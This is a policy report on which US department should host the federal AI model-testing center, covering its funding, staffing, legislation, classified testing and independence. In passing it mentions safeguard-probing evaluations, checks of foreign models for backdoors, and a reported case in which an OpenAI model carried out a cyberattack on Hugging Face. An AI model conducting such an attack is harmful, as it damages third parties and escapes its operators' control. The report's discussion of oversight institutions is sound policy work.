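# Where a US federal AI safety evaluator should sit: NIST, Commerce, Energy, War or State

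## The federal AI evaluator and the dispute over its location

The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) is a small US government office that tests advanced artificial intelligence (AI) models for dangerous capabilities. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the measurement and standards agency in the Department of Commerce. The Biden administration founded the office as the AI Safety Institute (AISI). The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and gave it its present name in the autumn of 2026. This report calls it "the Center" throughout. Almost since its founding, senators, researchers and campaigners have disagreed about which department or agency should host it and control its budget, staff and reporting line.

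### What the Center does

The Center works mainly on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. It needs the developer's consent to test a model before public release, and gets it through voluntary agreements, contracts under which developers give the Center access to their models without being legally required to. Google, Microsoft and xAI have made such agreements, according to *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, a July 2026 article in the AI policy publication Transformer. In these tests, called pre-deployment evaluations, staff give the model tasks to see what it can do and probe how well its safeguards hold, while the developer can still make changes.

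According to the Center's official NIST page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the Center leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may endanger national security and concentrates on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons".

Nuclear weapons are missing from that list, although discussions of AI risk usually include them with the other three, probably because of a national security memorandum that President Biden issued in October 2024. According to Wccftech's *Biden Admin Releases Sweeping Set Of Actions To Protect AI Misuse*, Biden gave the nuclear and radiological tests to the Department of Energy's National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which is responsible for nuclear weapons. The memorandum required the institute, as the Center was then called, to test whether at least two models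 could help with offensive cyber operations, speed up work on biological or chemical weapons, or behave maliciously without a human directing them. The Center therefore deals with nuclear risk indirectly, by coordinating with Energy. One channel for this was a taskforce on testing AI for national security, which the institute set up in November 2024 with experts from Commerce, Defense, Energy, Homeland Security, the National Security Agency and the National Institutes of Health, according to the Energy Department's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* (2024).

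The Center also assesses foreign models. In 2026, for instance, it examined GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The Center needed no agreement with Z.ai because GLM-5.2 is open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run it. In these assessments, staff examine how capable the model is and how widely people abroad are adopting it, and search for security flaws, including backdoors (hidden ways to make a system misbehave on cue).

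A third line of work is standards. The Center writes guidelines with other parts of NIST and helps industry develop voluntary standards. Its job also includes representing American interests abroad against what NIST calls "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. That duty fits a little awkwardly with testing, because it gives the Center something like a dual mandate, a duty both to promote an industry and to guard against its dangers, whatever the mission of its parent department.

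The organisation responsible for all this is small. It receives $10 million a year, and by November 2026 it had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its research, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News.

### What it cannot do

The Center cannot compel a developer to hand over a model or stop a release, and it cannot write binding rules. As Transformer pointed out, nobody at the AI companies or elsewhere in the federal government has a legal duty to listen to it. Congress has not written the Center's responsibilities into law. They rest on executive decision, so a later administration could end them the same way.

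President Trump's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (June 2026), left this position unchanged. It directs several departments to design a voluntary framework under which developers may give the government access to certain frontier models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. It also bars reading the section on the framework as authority for mandatory licensing or preclearance, the requirement of government approval before a release. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the military's signals intelligence agency, decides which models the framework covers, based on a classified test of their cyber capabilities. The other departments must consult Commerce, through the director of NIST. The order does not name the Center.

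A 2026 case showed how little the Center's findings bind anyone. The Commerce Department imposed export controls (legal limits on what may go to foreigners) on Mythos and Fable, two models from the developer Anthropic. The Center seems to have run its own tests only days before Anthropic took the technology offline. According to Transformer, those tests had little influence, and the decision came out of a struggle among officials and business leaders whom the president listened to. This is one outlet's reconstruction of a closed process, but it fits the Center's legal position, since nobody is required to follow its advice.

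### How it came to sit in NIST

The choice of NIST goes back to Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023. Biden asked NIST for guidance on evaluating the cyber and biological harms that AI might enable. He also required developers to tell the Commerce Department about their most advanced models, at first those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The Department of Energy had to build tools for judging whether a model's outputs could lead to chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber threats, so two departments had a claim to the work before the institute had a director. Four senators summarised these provisions in a letter of April 2024, which Senator Angus King's office printed in *King, Colleagues Unveil Bipartisan Framework to Identify, Minimize Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2024).

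On 7 February 2024 Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo announced that NIST would house the institute. She named Elizabeth Kelly, an economic policy adviser at the White House, as director, and Elham Tabassi, who had led NIST's voluntary framework for managing AI risks, as chief technology officer. According to NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership*, the institute was to support the responsibilities that Biden's order had assigned to Commerce, so the choice of host followed from the order's division of tasks. Officials did not compare NIST with any other home there or in the longer Commerce Department release of the same title. In a memorandum of October 2024 Biden made the institute a key hub of the government's work on AI safety and gave the Energy Department what that department called "a substantial role".

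The change of administration put the institute's name and purpose in doubt, but not its location. In May 2025 the plan was to rename it the Center for AI Safety and Leadership and keep its responsibilities largely the same, according to sources in Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership*. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the change on 3 June, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand*, and by then "safety" had been dropped from the name. The word is also missing from the list of tasks in the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, which repeatedly mentions security, competition and American dominance of international standards. In the statement, Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations" had been imposed under the guise of national security and promised that such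 standards would no longer limit innovators. He then said that the Center would keep AI systems secure to national security standards. In an opinion piece the next day, Carvao (2025) found this language somewhat contradictory and saw a shift of emphasis from safety to secure innovation.

It is less clear how much changed in substance. In MacKenzie's post *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed the announcement as a continuation of the core mission under a new name. The task list partly supports this view, since it still included model testing under voluntary agreements. Lutnick also confirmed that the Center would remain within NIST and work with other Commerce bureaus, including the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls.

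The 2026 renaming came instead from an executive order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), which Trump signed on 29 September. It requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" on websites and in correspondence, reports and other non-statutory documents. Agencies need not alter earlier regulations or contracts, according to the text in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*. The new term has the same scope as the existing legal definition of artificial intelligence, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*.

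The Center's own name almost certainly changed in the two weeks after that order. NIST edited its general page on the subject, now titled *Super intelligence*, on 30 September, and by 12 October Reuters was using the name CAISSI in a report carried by CNA as *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. The official page lists the same tasks as in June 2025, nearly word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI". It still uses "Department of Defense", although the administration has called the department the Department of War since September 2025.

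### Other hosts, from 2024 onwards

On 16 April 2024, ten weeks after Raimondo's announcement, Senators Mitt Romney and Jerry Moran (both Republicans), Jack Reed (a Democrat) and King (an independent) published a plan in which Commerce was only one option. AGORA, a collection of AI policy documents, includes their two-page proposal, *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024).

What they had in mind was a regulator. Companies that sell or rent large amounts of computing power would report big customers to it. Developers would notify it before they began to train a frontier model, and before release they would submit the model for evaluation and obtain a licence. The licences would come in tiers: a low-risk model might go out as open source, a riskier one only to vetted customers. The regulator would consider only whether the model had sufficient safeguards against four dangers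 (biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear). As to who should hold these powers, the senators offered Congress four options:

- **An interagency coordinating body.** Its model would be the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, in which several departments jointly review foreign investments in American businesses. The senators' reason was that such a body could draw on each agency's specialists and keep the agencies in touch with one another.
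- **The Department of Commerce.** It could use NIST and BIS to do the work.
- **The Department of Energy.** It has expertise in high-performance computing and oversees the national laboratories, its network of research laboratories, most of them under contractors' management. It also has long experience with restricted data, classified information and national security.
- **A new agency.** Frontier models pose novel risks that do not fit neatly into any existing agency's jurisdiction.

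The senators did not rank these options, and they asked for public comments by 17 May, according to Senator Jack Reed's office (*Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*). They supported the Energy option by listing things the department knows how to do, but for Commerce they listed only two offices it already has, NIST and BIS. Still, pairing those offices makes sense for a body that must both measure and license, because NIST does measurement and BIS already administers export licences. Defense, State and Homeland Security are not among the options.

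The senators were looking for a home for licensing powers that the Center has never had, so their list doesn't settle where the present Center belongs. A department that can refuse a company a license may be a poor place for testers who depend on that company's goodwill, and a department that suits those testers may be a poor place for licensing. The senators wanted the same staff wherever the powers went, namely AI scientists and engineers, and specialists in biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear security, whom other agencies could lend.

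The question also came up the same day in a much less formal setting, the web forum LessWrong, where many AI safety researchers write. NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute* records that Raimondo named Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, as the institute's head of AI safety. In a LessWrong thread about the appointment, *Paul Christiano named as US AI Safety Institute Head of AI*, one participant doubted that NIST was a natural home for such research. The participant suggested the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, the national laboratories, or something like the task force Britain had set up, and thought the RAND Corporation or a university might do outside government. Having just read a summary of the senators' framework, the participant preferred all its other options to Commerce, but thought only a specialised new agency would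 be ideal, and that such an agency ought to have a high bar to clear.

Another participant replied that, before Biden's order, it was quite unclear where the government should put these evaluations. One could make a strong case for Homeland Security, Energy or some interagency arrangement, the participant argued, since Commerce and NIST seldom take on work so centred on national security. But now that the order had given NIST the job, people who cared about evaluations should clearly put their effort there. A third view in the thread was that NIST might be better suited than research groups to turning tests of dangerous capabilities into explicit, objective standards.

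These are the opinions of forum commenters, and the first admitted to not knowing American institutions well. The distinction between the two questions is still useful. An evaluator already at work could lose agreements and staff in a move, so even if another host would have been better in 2023, moving there later may not be worthwhile. However, the second answer relied on Biden's order, and a later president can reassign the work by issuing a new one.

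ControlAI, a campaign group worried about AI, recommended against housing the institute in the Department of Defense or the intelligence agencies. It argued that legal restrictions on how those bodies deal with "US persons", a category that includes American companies, would make it hard for the institute to work with American developers.

### The talks of July 2026

By the summer of 2026, a bill in the House Science Committee, the AI Security and Innovation Act, called for a study of moving the Center out of NIST but keeping it in Commerce. One section of a broader draft, the Great American AI Act, would make that move outright. In July, Transformer reported that some lawmakers had also discussed moving the Center to another department, "like the Department of Energy, War, or State".

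Transformer's main reason for housing the Center outside Commerce is that the department exists chiefly to promote economic growth, which may at times be at odds with putting safety first, as the Center is meant to do. Its other reasons are the strengths of other departments. Energy has national security resources and a supercomputing agreement with AI companies, State has expertise in international diplomacy, and War has expertise in military use.

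The evidence for this is thin, as it comes from two unnamed sources who spoke to Transformer about talks within the committee. Transformer did not identify the lawmakers or make clear whether the reasons were theirs, the sources' or the writer's own. It called the conversations preliminary and did not expect the Center to move out of NIST any time soon, "much less to a different department". Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI attributed the talks to growing awareness of cybersecurity risks and the government's chaotic response to Mythos.

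## What a host department controls

The lawmakers who discussed moving the Center focused on the departments' missions and expertise. A move would also affect the staff's everyday work, because the host department pays them, provides their computers, decides whether to pass on their reports, and can usually replace their director.

### One evaluation from start to finish

GPT-5.6, a family of three models that OpenAI launched in June 2026, went through most of the stages of a pre-deployment evaluation. Less is public about the Center's role, but official documents and other cases provide some of the missing details.

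The developer has to grant access before an evaluator can test its model. The Straits Times' *OpenAI defers public roll-out of GPT‑5.6* reports that OpenAI presented its plans and the models' capabilities to the government before the GPT‑5.6 launch. The Center usually gets access through a voluntary agreement, and its host influences the terms. In May 2026, NIST announced agreements with three companies that allow tests before and after release. ExecutiveGov's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (2026) says these built on earlier partnerships, which the parties had renegotiated to fit directives from Commerce Secretary Lutnick and the White House's AI Action Plan. The same month, Transformer reported, the Commerce Department removed a description of the new agreements from its website without explanation.

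Companies also want to know what will happen to the information they hand over. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), the voluntary framework in Trump's June order includes intellectual-property and nondisclosure requirements, and its assessments may build on the Center's existing tests. In *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), the law firm Ropes & Gray still advised companies to weigh the competitive risks before taking part.

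The AI Security and Innovation Act would let the Center make firmer promises to companies about the information they share. The June 2026 text, the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), would exempt that information from freedom-of-information requests. The Center could publish it only with the company's consent, and no federal, state, local or tribal government could use it to regulate the activity concerned.

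The Center needs people to test models. NIST's *Careers at CAISSI* lists six teams, including one for cyber capabilities and one for chemistry and biology. None was hiring at the end of September 2026. Employees must be US citizens and normally work in person in Washington or San Francisco.

Pay is a serious obstacle to hiring. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), told a House hearing in July that experts who can do this testing could easily earn more in private companies. He wanted to recruit them for "tours of duty", according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The House bill would let the commerce secretary appoint up to 15 specialists outside the normal hiring rules and pay them up to the vice president's salary. A host department that already had such exemptions could start recruiting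 without waiting for Congress.

Evaluating a model also takes a lot of computing and staff time, especially when the model is an agent, which carries out tasks without step-by-step human instructions. Sayash Kapoor, an incoming assistant professor at Berkeley, gave the Associated Press the example of an agent that books a flight. An evaluator who checks only whether it booked the right flight can miss a big mistake along the way, so someone has to examine every step.

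Some tests also require classified information. To judge whether a model would really help an attacker, evaluators may have to know which weaknesses hostile states are looking for, or which defences the government keeps secret. They then need security clearances and computers approved for classified material, which the host department must arrange if it doesn't already have them. Trump's June order gave the departments of the Treasury, War and Homeland Security 60 days to set up the process for classified cyber tests, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). The House bill would instead let the Center run both classified and unclassified evaluations.

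The Center has to do all this on about $15 million for 2026, by Transformer's estimate. That includes its $10 million appropriation and one year of a two-year, $10 million loan from the government's Technology Modernization Fund. Transformer also calculated that Britain's AI Security Institute, the Center's counterpart, has almost six times as much money and more than three times the staff. The Associated Press put the funding gap at about eightfold, mainly because it left out the loan. By either count, the British institute has between $80 million and $90 million a year.

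After testing, the Center's staff write up their findings, and one team produces reports, briefings and memos for officials. Formally, the Center reports directly to the NIST director, who answers to the commerce secretary. The House bill would let the Center's director send assessments straight to OSTP and the National Security Council, the president's forum for security policy. The director would also take part in any White House process on AI policy.

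The officials who acted on GPT-5.6 were outside Commerce. At the administration's request, OpenAI limited the launch to a small group of customers, subject to case-by-case approval. The request followed concerns from two White House offices, OSTP and the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* (Kundu, 2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, thought extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea" but disliked the government choosing his customers.

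Transformer described the Center as only peripherally involved in delaying and then approving GPT-5.6. Reuters, citing the news site The Information, reported that around April Lutnick had invited the heads of those same two White House offices to co-manage the Center. If so, it is odd that the Center played so little part, because it would have had direct access to the people making the decision. Its findings may have reached them privately, though.

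The host department's last decision is whether to publish the evaluator's findings. OpenAI's safety document for GPT-5.6 lists several vulnerabilities that the British institute found and none from the Center. The Center may have found some and kept its results confidential. In June, the administration had stopped it from publishing model assessments, according to Transformer, and by August members of Congress were asking why.

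### Criteria for comparing hosts

A host can help or hinder an evaluation at each of these stages, so the same questions apply to every department that might house the Center.

| Criterion | What to ask about a host |
|---|---|
| Access to developers | Will companies hand over unreleased models and trust the host with the results? |
| Technical staff and pay | Can it hire quickly and pay enough to compete with industry? |
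| Computing power | Does it have machines for long, repeated tests, including classified ones? |
| Classified information | Does it have clearances, secure rooms and intelligence about threats? |
| Money | How much could the Center expect, and what would it compete with for funds? |
| Route to decision-makers | How many people stand between the testers and someone who can act? |
| Freedom to publish | Who can hold back a report? |
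| Protection from political pressure | Who can fire the director or redirect the work, and how easily? |

Staff and access to models come first, because an evaluator that lacks either has no results to classify or publish. Open-weight models are a partial exception, since the evaluator can get them without an agreement but still needs staff to test them.

The same feature of a department can help it on one criterion and hurt it on another, and secrecy is the clearest example. A host with intelligence about real threats can design better tests, but it will find it harder to release the results. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, told the Associated Press that the administration was presenting model safety as a national security matter requiring executive discretion and secrecy. He thought this overshadowed risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights, and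 wanted officials to explain their decisions in public.

There is a good argument for full publication, but it also has risks. A detailed account of how a model helped with a pathogen could help someone else do the same. The Center could publish a summary and keep the method secret, but whoever decides what goes into the summary will probably work for the host department.

An evaluator close to power can lose its independence. In November, the Associated Press covered the Center's informal reporting to the White House. It found critics who feared that officials might alter or mute the Center's findings to please the technology industry, while others expected the Center to gain prominence and perhaps money. Both could happen. The White House had already shown its control over the Center in April, when it removed the new head, Collin Burns, four days into the job. Transformer attributed the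 removal partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic, where Burns had worked as a researcher.

The British institute's experience suggests that the conflict isn't absolute. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, yet developers still publish the institute's findings in their safety documents. But this is a single, well-connected institute whose government wants its results, so it is weak evidence of what would happen under a government that didn't want them.

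Developers may also share less with a department that can punish them, which is presumably why the House bill would stop governments from using information that companies gave the Center to regulate those companies. That limit could matter a great deal if a company's own material showed a serious danger, because the Center could warn other agencies, but they could not use that material to regulate the activity in question.

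### Legal routes for a move

The Center would be easiest to move within Commerce. Raimondo placed it in NIST by announcement, and no statute requires it to stay there, so Lutnick could probably transfer it to another part of the department by order. He would normally have to notify the appropriations committees. He could not move it to Energy or State by order, because a secretary has no power over other departments.

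A president can reassign some of the evaluator's work by executive order. In June, Trump gave the classified cyber tests to other departments without moving the Center. Such an order doesn't automatically transfer funding, because officials may move money between appropriation accounts only where a statute allows it. A new host might have to pay for the work from its own budget at first, and it would probably need new agreements with developers.

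Congress can put the Center anywhere by statute. The House bill would require the commerce secretary to establish it in NIST within 60 days. That would give the Center a firmer legal footing but take away the secretary's freedom to move it, so anyone who wants a different host has a reason to settle the question before Congress codifies the Center. The bill allows the secretary to study a transfer but doesn't require it, so that provision would do little to settle the question.

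Between 1932 and 1984, Congress periodically gave presidents reorganization authority, a faster way to rearrange agencies. The president could submit a plan, which Congress would consider under special rules. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Reorganization Authority* (2025), presidents submitted more than 100 plans. Many were minor, but Richard Nixon used one to create the Environmental Protection Agency in 1970, and Jimmy Carter to create the Federal Emergency Management Agency in 1978.

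For most of that period a plan took effect unless Congress rejected it, and from 1949 a vote in either chamber was enough to reject it. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha* that Congress could not overrule the executive through votes that never went to the president for signature. Congress then required both chambers to approve a plan and the president to sign it, as with an ordinary law but on a faster timetable. No president used the new procedure before it expired at the end of 1984, and Congress has not revived it, despite requests from several presidents.

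The latest attempt to renew the authority would not help the Center much. The House bill, U.S. Congress' *Reorganizing Government Act of 2025* (2025), joined the measures awaiting action by the full House in January 2026. It would renew the authority only through 2026 and, as the Congressional Research Service explained, would forbid any plan that caused a net increase in federal employees or spending. A president could use such a plan to move the Center, but could give it the larger staff and budget its supporters want only by making cuts elsewhere in the plan. For now, fully transferring the Center and its money to another department requires an ordinary act of Congress.

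### Committees and spending bills

The host department also determines which congressional committees oversee the Center. The House sent the original bill, U.S. Congress' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), to its Science Committee, which oversees NIST. Under the amended text, the commerce secretary would report every year to that committee and to the Senate Commerce Committee. If the Center moved to War, the armed services committees would oversee it. At State, the House Foreign Affairs and Senate Foreign Relations committees would. Oversight of Energy is split between the House Science Committee, which covers its civilian research, and the armed services committees, which cover the NNSA.

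Committees tend to protect their jurisdiction, so the members who have worked hardest on the Center have a reason to keep it where they can oversee it. That may be why the proposed study covers only Commerce. Jurisdiction doesn't have to prevent a move, though. The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, the science law that the bill would amend, passed as part of that year's defense authorization act.

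An authorization law permits spending up to a certain sum, but a separate appropriation law provides the money, which may be much less. Congress divides annual appropriations among twelve bills, each with its own subcommittee and overall limit. In the bill for Commerce, Justice and science, the Center competes with NASA, the FBI and the rest of NIST. Energy's money comes from a bill that also pays for nuclear weapons and water projects. The defense bill is by far the largest, so it could most easily absorb an extra $100 million, but a small office would also be easiest to overlook there.

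In June 2026, the House Science Committee voted unanimously to authorize $20 million a year for the Center from 2027 to 2032, twice the $10 million Congress had appropriated in each of the previous three years. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who sponsored the bill, called this "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million. He withdrew the amendment, admitting that nobody yet knew exactly how much the Center needed, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). He also withdrew an amendment to lift the cap on specially paid experts.

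Transformer's sources instead blamed a rule that keeps new bills from authorizing more than a ceiling set by the House Appropriations Committee, then $20 million. They said the rule had stopped larger amendments before anyone formally introduced them. The two accounts differ on procedure, but the rule would explain why the Science Committee's chairman, Brian Babin, supported a larger sum while warning against anything that might "undermine future progress on the bill". The ceiling matters for the choice of host because the Science Committee's enthusiasm isn't enough to secure more money. Even if the bill passes, appropriators could keep providing $10 million.

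### What research on agency design finds

Lewis argues in *Presidents and the Politics of Agency Design* that politicians try to make their policies last by designing agencies that others, particularly later presidents, will find hard to control. He calls this insulation. Common methods include fixed terms for directors, limits on firing them, boards with members from both parties, and a location outside the departments. Selin and Lewis's *Sourcebook of United States Executive Agencies* (2018), a reference work for a federal agency called the Administrative Conference of the United States, describes how the structures of federal agencies differ.

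An agency can be insulated while inside a department. The insulated bodies listed for Lewis's book include the NNSA, which is part of the Department of Energy. The Center might therefore gain some protection while staying in Commerce, if Congress wrote the right terms into law.

Lewis tested his ideas on agencies created since the Second World War, which he identified by checking fifty years of the government's official manual at five-year intervals. In a 2002 article, *Agencies by Presidential Design*, he and William Howell examined 425 agencies founded between 1946 and 1995. Those founded by executive action were significantly less likely to be insulated from presidential control than those Congress founded by statute. The Center was founded by executive action, so its exposure to the White House is typical of such agencies.

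A statute does not necessarily protect an agency by itself. Congress may legislate because it distrusts a president, and add protections for the same reason. The terms matter more, and those of the House bill are weak. The commerce secretary would appoint the director, with no fixed term and no limit on dismissal. Publication would be optional, and the whole section would expire after five years. Transformer expected codification to help insulate the Center from political influence and make it harder to abolish. The bill would protect the Center from abolition fairly well until the section expired, but it would do little to stop a White House from removing another director or withholding another report.

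More insulation is not always better. Lewis and Selin's *Political Control and the Forms of Agency Independence* starts from the principle that an agency's policies are legitimate only if elected officials can hold it accountable. Lack of accountability is less of a concern for an office that only tests and advises than for one that can block a product, so the right amount of protection for the Center depends partly on whether Congress later gives it licensing powers.

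This research is also limited because much of it relies on the laws that founded the agencies, and those laws change. Congress amended the Department of Energy's founding statute more than 40 times between 1977 and 2013. Practice can also change without a change in the law. At the end of September 2026, the Center's careers page still listed it as reporting directly to the NIST director, but within six weeks former officials told the Associated Press that its staff had been asked to report informally to the White House.

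## NIST as host

Congress founded NIST in 1901 as the National Bureau of Standards, and measurement is still its main work. Its scientists develop reliable ways to measure things, then help companies agree on voluntary standards. That experience is useful to an office that tests AI models, but NIST has little money to spare for one and little influence over national security decisions.

### What NIST offers an evaluator

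A model's capabilities are hard to measure. Its score may change with the wording of a question or the number of attempts it gets, and testers often use a second model to grade the answers, which introduces more errors. In December 2025 CAISI, as the Center then called itself, listed current projects to assess the use of models as graders, check whether benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) were statistically valid, and prepare a technical report on how to estimate uncertainty. An official deciding whether to delay a release needs this work to judge whether a jump in a model's hacking score is real or due to chance.

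NIST has a reputation for neutrality, earned partly by testing products it has no stake in. For years it has tested face recognition software that companies submit voluntarily and published the results side by side. A bad result may embarrass a company, but NIST can't fine it or take its software off the market.

The lack of regulatory power probably also makes AI developers more willing to share their models. By May 2026 the Center had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to ExecutiveGov. Developers often supplied versions with weaker safeguards or none, so that testers could see what a model would do without them. A company would hesitate to give such a version to an agency that could punish it.

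Still, the 40 evaluations only show that companies cooperate with a body that doesn't regulate them. They may have other reasons to cooperate, such as free expert testing or goodwill in Washington. NIST also offers them limited protection, because its parent department, Commerce, does regulate. Commerce imposed export controls on Anthropic's models only days after the Center seems to have tested them. Congress could forbid the Center to regulate under any host, though NIST's reputation would be harder to transfer.

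Lawmakers of both parties seem comfortable with NIST's way of working. The House Science Committee approved ten AI bills on 25 June 2026, and seven of them gave NIST tasks, from guidelines on preparing federal data to a voluntary programme for reporting flaws in AI systems. In October two congressmen proposed that NIST also develop voluntary standards for protecting models from foreign exploitation (MeriTalk, *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards*). But each new task competes with the Center for NIST's attention and possibly its money.

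### Money, people and pay

Published figures for the Center's budget range from $10 million to $15 million, depending on whether they include a year's share of its loan from the federal Technology Modernization Fund. Congress appropriated "up to $10 million" for the 2026 fiscal year, according to Roll Call, so even the lower figure is a maximum. The higher figure is a better guide to what the Center can spend in 2026, but the loan covers only two years, so the lower figure is a better guide to what it can expect each year.

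The Center may also have to pay the loan back. According to the House Science Committee's record of the June session, Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, offered an amendment covering appropriations and "reimbursement of loans", then withdrew it. If the Center's funding stayed at $10 million and repayments came out of that, it would have less for its work than before it borrowed. Because of the loan, the $20 million proposed in Obernolte's bill is only a third more than the Center can spend now.

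None of these sums pays for many people. If each employee costs a round $250,000 a year in salary, benefits and office space, $10 million covers 40 people and leaves nothing for computing. The Center stretches its budget by bringing in guest researchers and working with outside groups. In March 2026, it joined the nonprofit OpenMined to develop ways of evaluating AI systems without exposing confidential data. The Center seems to be short of staff more than skill. Transformer wrote that it is widely credited with having some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, including Christiano.

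NIST can already appoint up to 15 "critical technical experts" under a limited exemption from federal pay rules, but those positions are for the whole agency, and the authority expires five years after Congress granted it. The Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* would raise the number to 30 and extend the authority to the end of 2035. Obernolte's bill would instead give the Center 15 experts of its own, who could each earn up to a little under $300,000 a year.

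That would help with recruitment, although it still wouldn't match what the leading AI companies pay. It would also be expensive for such a small office, since fifteen people at the top rate would cost more than $4 million a year in salaries, over a fifth of the $20 million. Obernolte's two withdrawn amendments, to lift the cap on experts and to authorize $100 million, make most sense together, because with no cap but only $20 million, the Center would soon have to choose between hiring experts and buying computers.

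At a hearing in July, Obernolte again said the Center would need "closer to $100 million a year", FedScoop reported. He pointed to OpenAI's disclosure that week that one of its models had carried out a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models. Lofgren had said in June she would have supported the $100 million amendment. Kratsios agreed that the Center could "certainly benefit from more resources" but didn't endorse a figure. Obernolte had conceded in June that nobody knew the right sum, so his $100 million, ten times the current appropriation, is best read as a rough idea of scale.

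The rest of NIST is poorly placed to make up the difference. In 2025 it lost staff in the administration's cuts to the federal workforce, and the White House asked Congress to reduce its budget. More cuts may follow. In July 2026 Kratsios told the House Science Committee that overall federal funding for scientific research would fall in 2027 (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). A NIST director under that pressure could protect the Center only by taking resources from other laboratories.

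### Classified tests and influence

The Center takes part in classified testing. Its May 2026 agreements provide for this, and experts from other agencies can join through its interagency taskforce. This works for occasional tests with borrowed people and facilities. To test every major model this way, the Center would need both many more staff with security clearances and secure computers powerful enough to run the models. It would be hard to pay for those out of $20 million.

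NIST's weak position in Washington is a separate problem, and rank alone doesn't explain it. The head of NIST is an under secretary of commerce, as is Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS. When the White House first responded to Anthropic's Mythos, the officials who weighed in included Kessler, Lutnick, the Treasury secretary and several White House aides, but nobody from NIST, according to a Politico list that Transformer repeated. Chris Fall, who then led the Center, held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials the following Monday.

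The most likely explanation is that Kessler had a legal power to use and NIST did not. Officials choosing between export controls and another restriction need the person who can impose them, but they need only a briefing from the person who measured the model. The Center's lack of regulatory power helps it obtain models, but probably also keeps it out of decisions about them. Some lawmakers who want mandatory testing have turned to other agencies to do it. A House bill from November 2026 would require developers to submit their models to the NSA, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

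### The House bill

Obernolte's AI Security and Innovation Act, H.R. 9363, would keep the Center in NIST and try to fix some of these weaknesses by law. He introduced it on 18 June 2026 with one Democrat, Valerie Foushee, and three Republicans, including the committee's chairman, Babin, according to the U.S. Congress record. A week later the committee replaced the bill's text with a revised version and approved it 29 to 0.

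Under the revised text, the Center would measure AI's risks to national and economic security and help companies and agencies share information about them. Its voluntary evaluations would cover nuclear and radiological threats as well as cyber, chemical and biological ones, giving it a formal role in the first two, which Biden's memorandum had left to Energy. The director would have to consult the secretaries of energy, defense and homeland security, and the intelligence agencies.

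The bill would give the Center's director direct access to the White House, which might have brought Fall into the discussions earlier during the Mythos affair. But the bill explicitly denies the director any regulatory, rulemaking or enforcement authority, so nobody would have to act on his advice.

The revisions moved the Center further from standards and towards security. An earlier congressional draft, dated 16 June, required it to publish standards, guidelines and best practices after consulting AI developers. The committee's text drops both duties and leaves standards mainly to NIST's other laboratories, which the Center would support. The bill would also rename the Center the Center for AI Security and Innovation, although a clerical amendment at the end still uses "Standards" in the name.

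The committee also changed the definition of what the Center would test. The June draft applied to "covered frontier systems", a term the Center would have defined with NIST's head. The later text covers any AI system whose characteristics and capabilities have implications for national or economic security, which could include a specialised biology model that isn't considered a frontier model. The Center would work out the details within 180 days in coordination with OSTP, the director of national intelligence and the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, giving three outside offices a say in its remit.

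Publication would remain optional, but under the new text anything the Center publishes must go through the same internal review as papers from NIST's laboratories, as far as the director finds this practicable. Scientific review should catch mistakes and might make it harder for an official to rewrite a finding, but it wouldn't stop the director, or someone above the director, from deciding not to publish.

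The House Science Committee passed three more amendments that day, each by voice vote. Bill Foster's provides for AI agent standards, Foushee's adds research on explaining and interpreting how models work, and George Whitesides's would have the Center assess trends in AI systems that carry out AI research autonomously. The committee gave the Center more work but left the $20 million unchanged.

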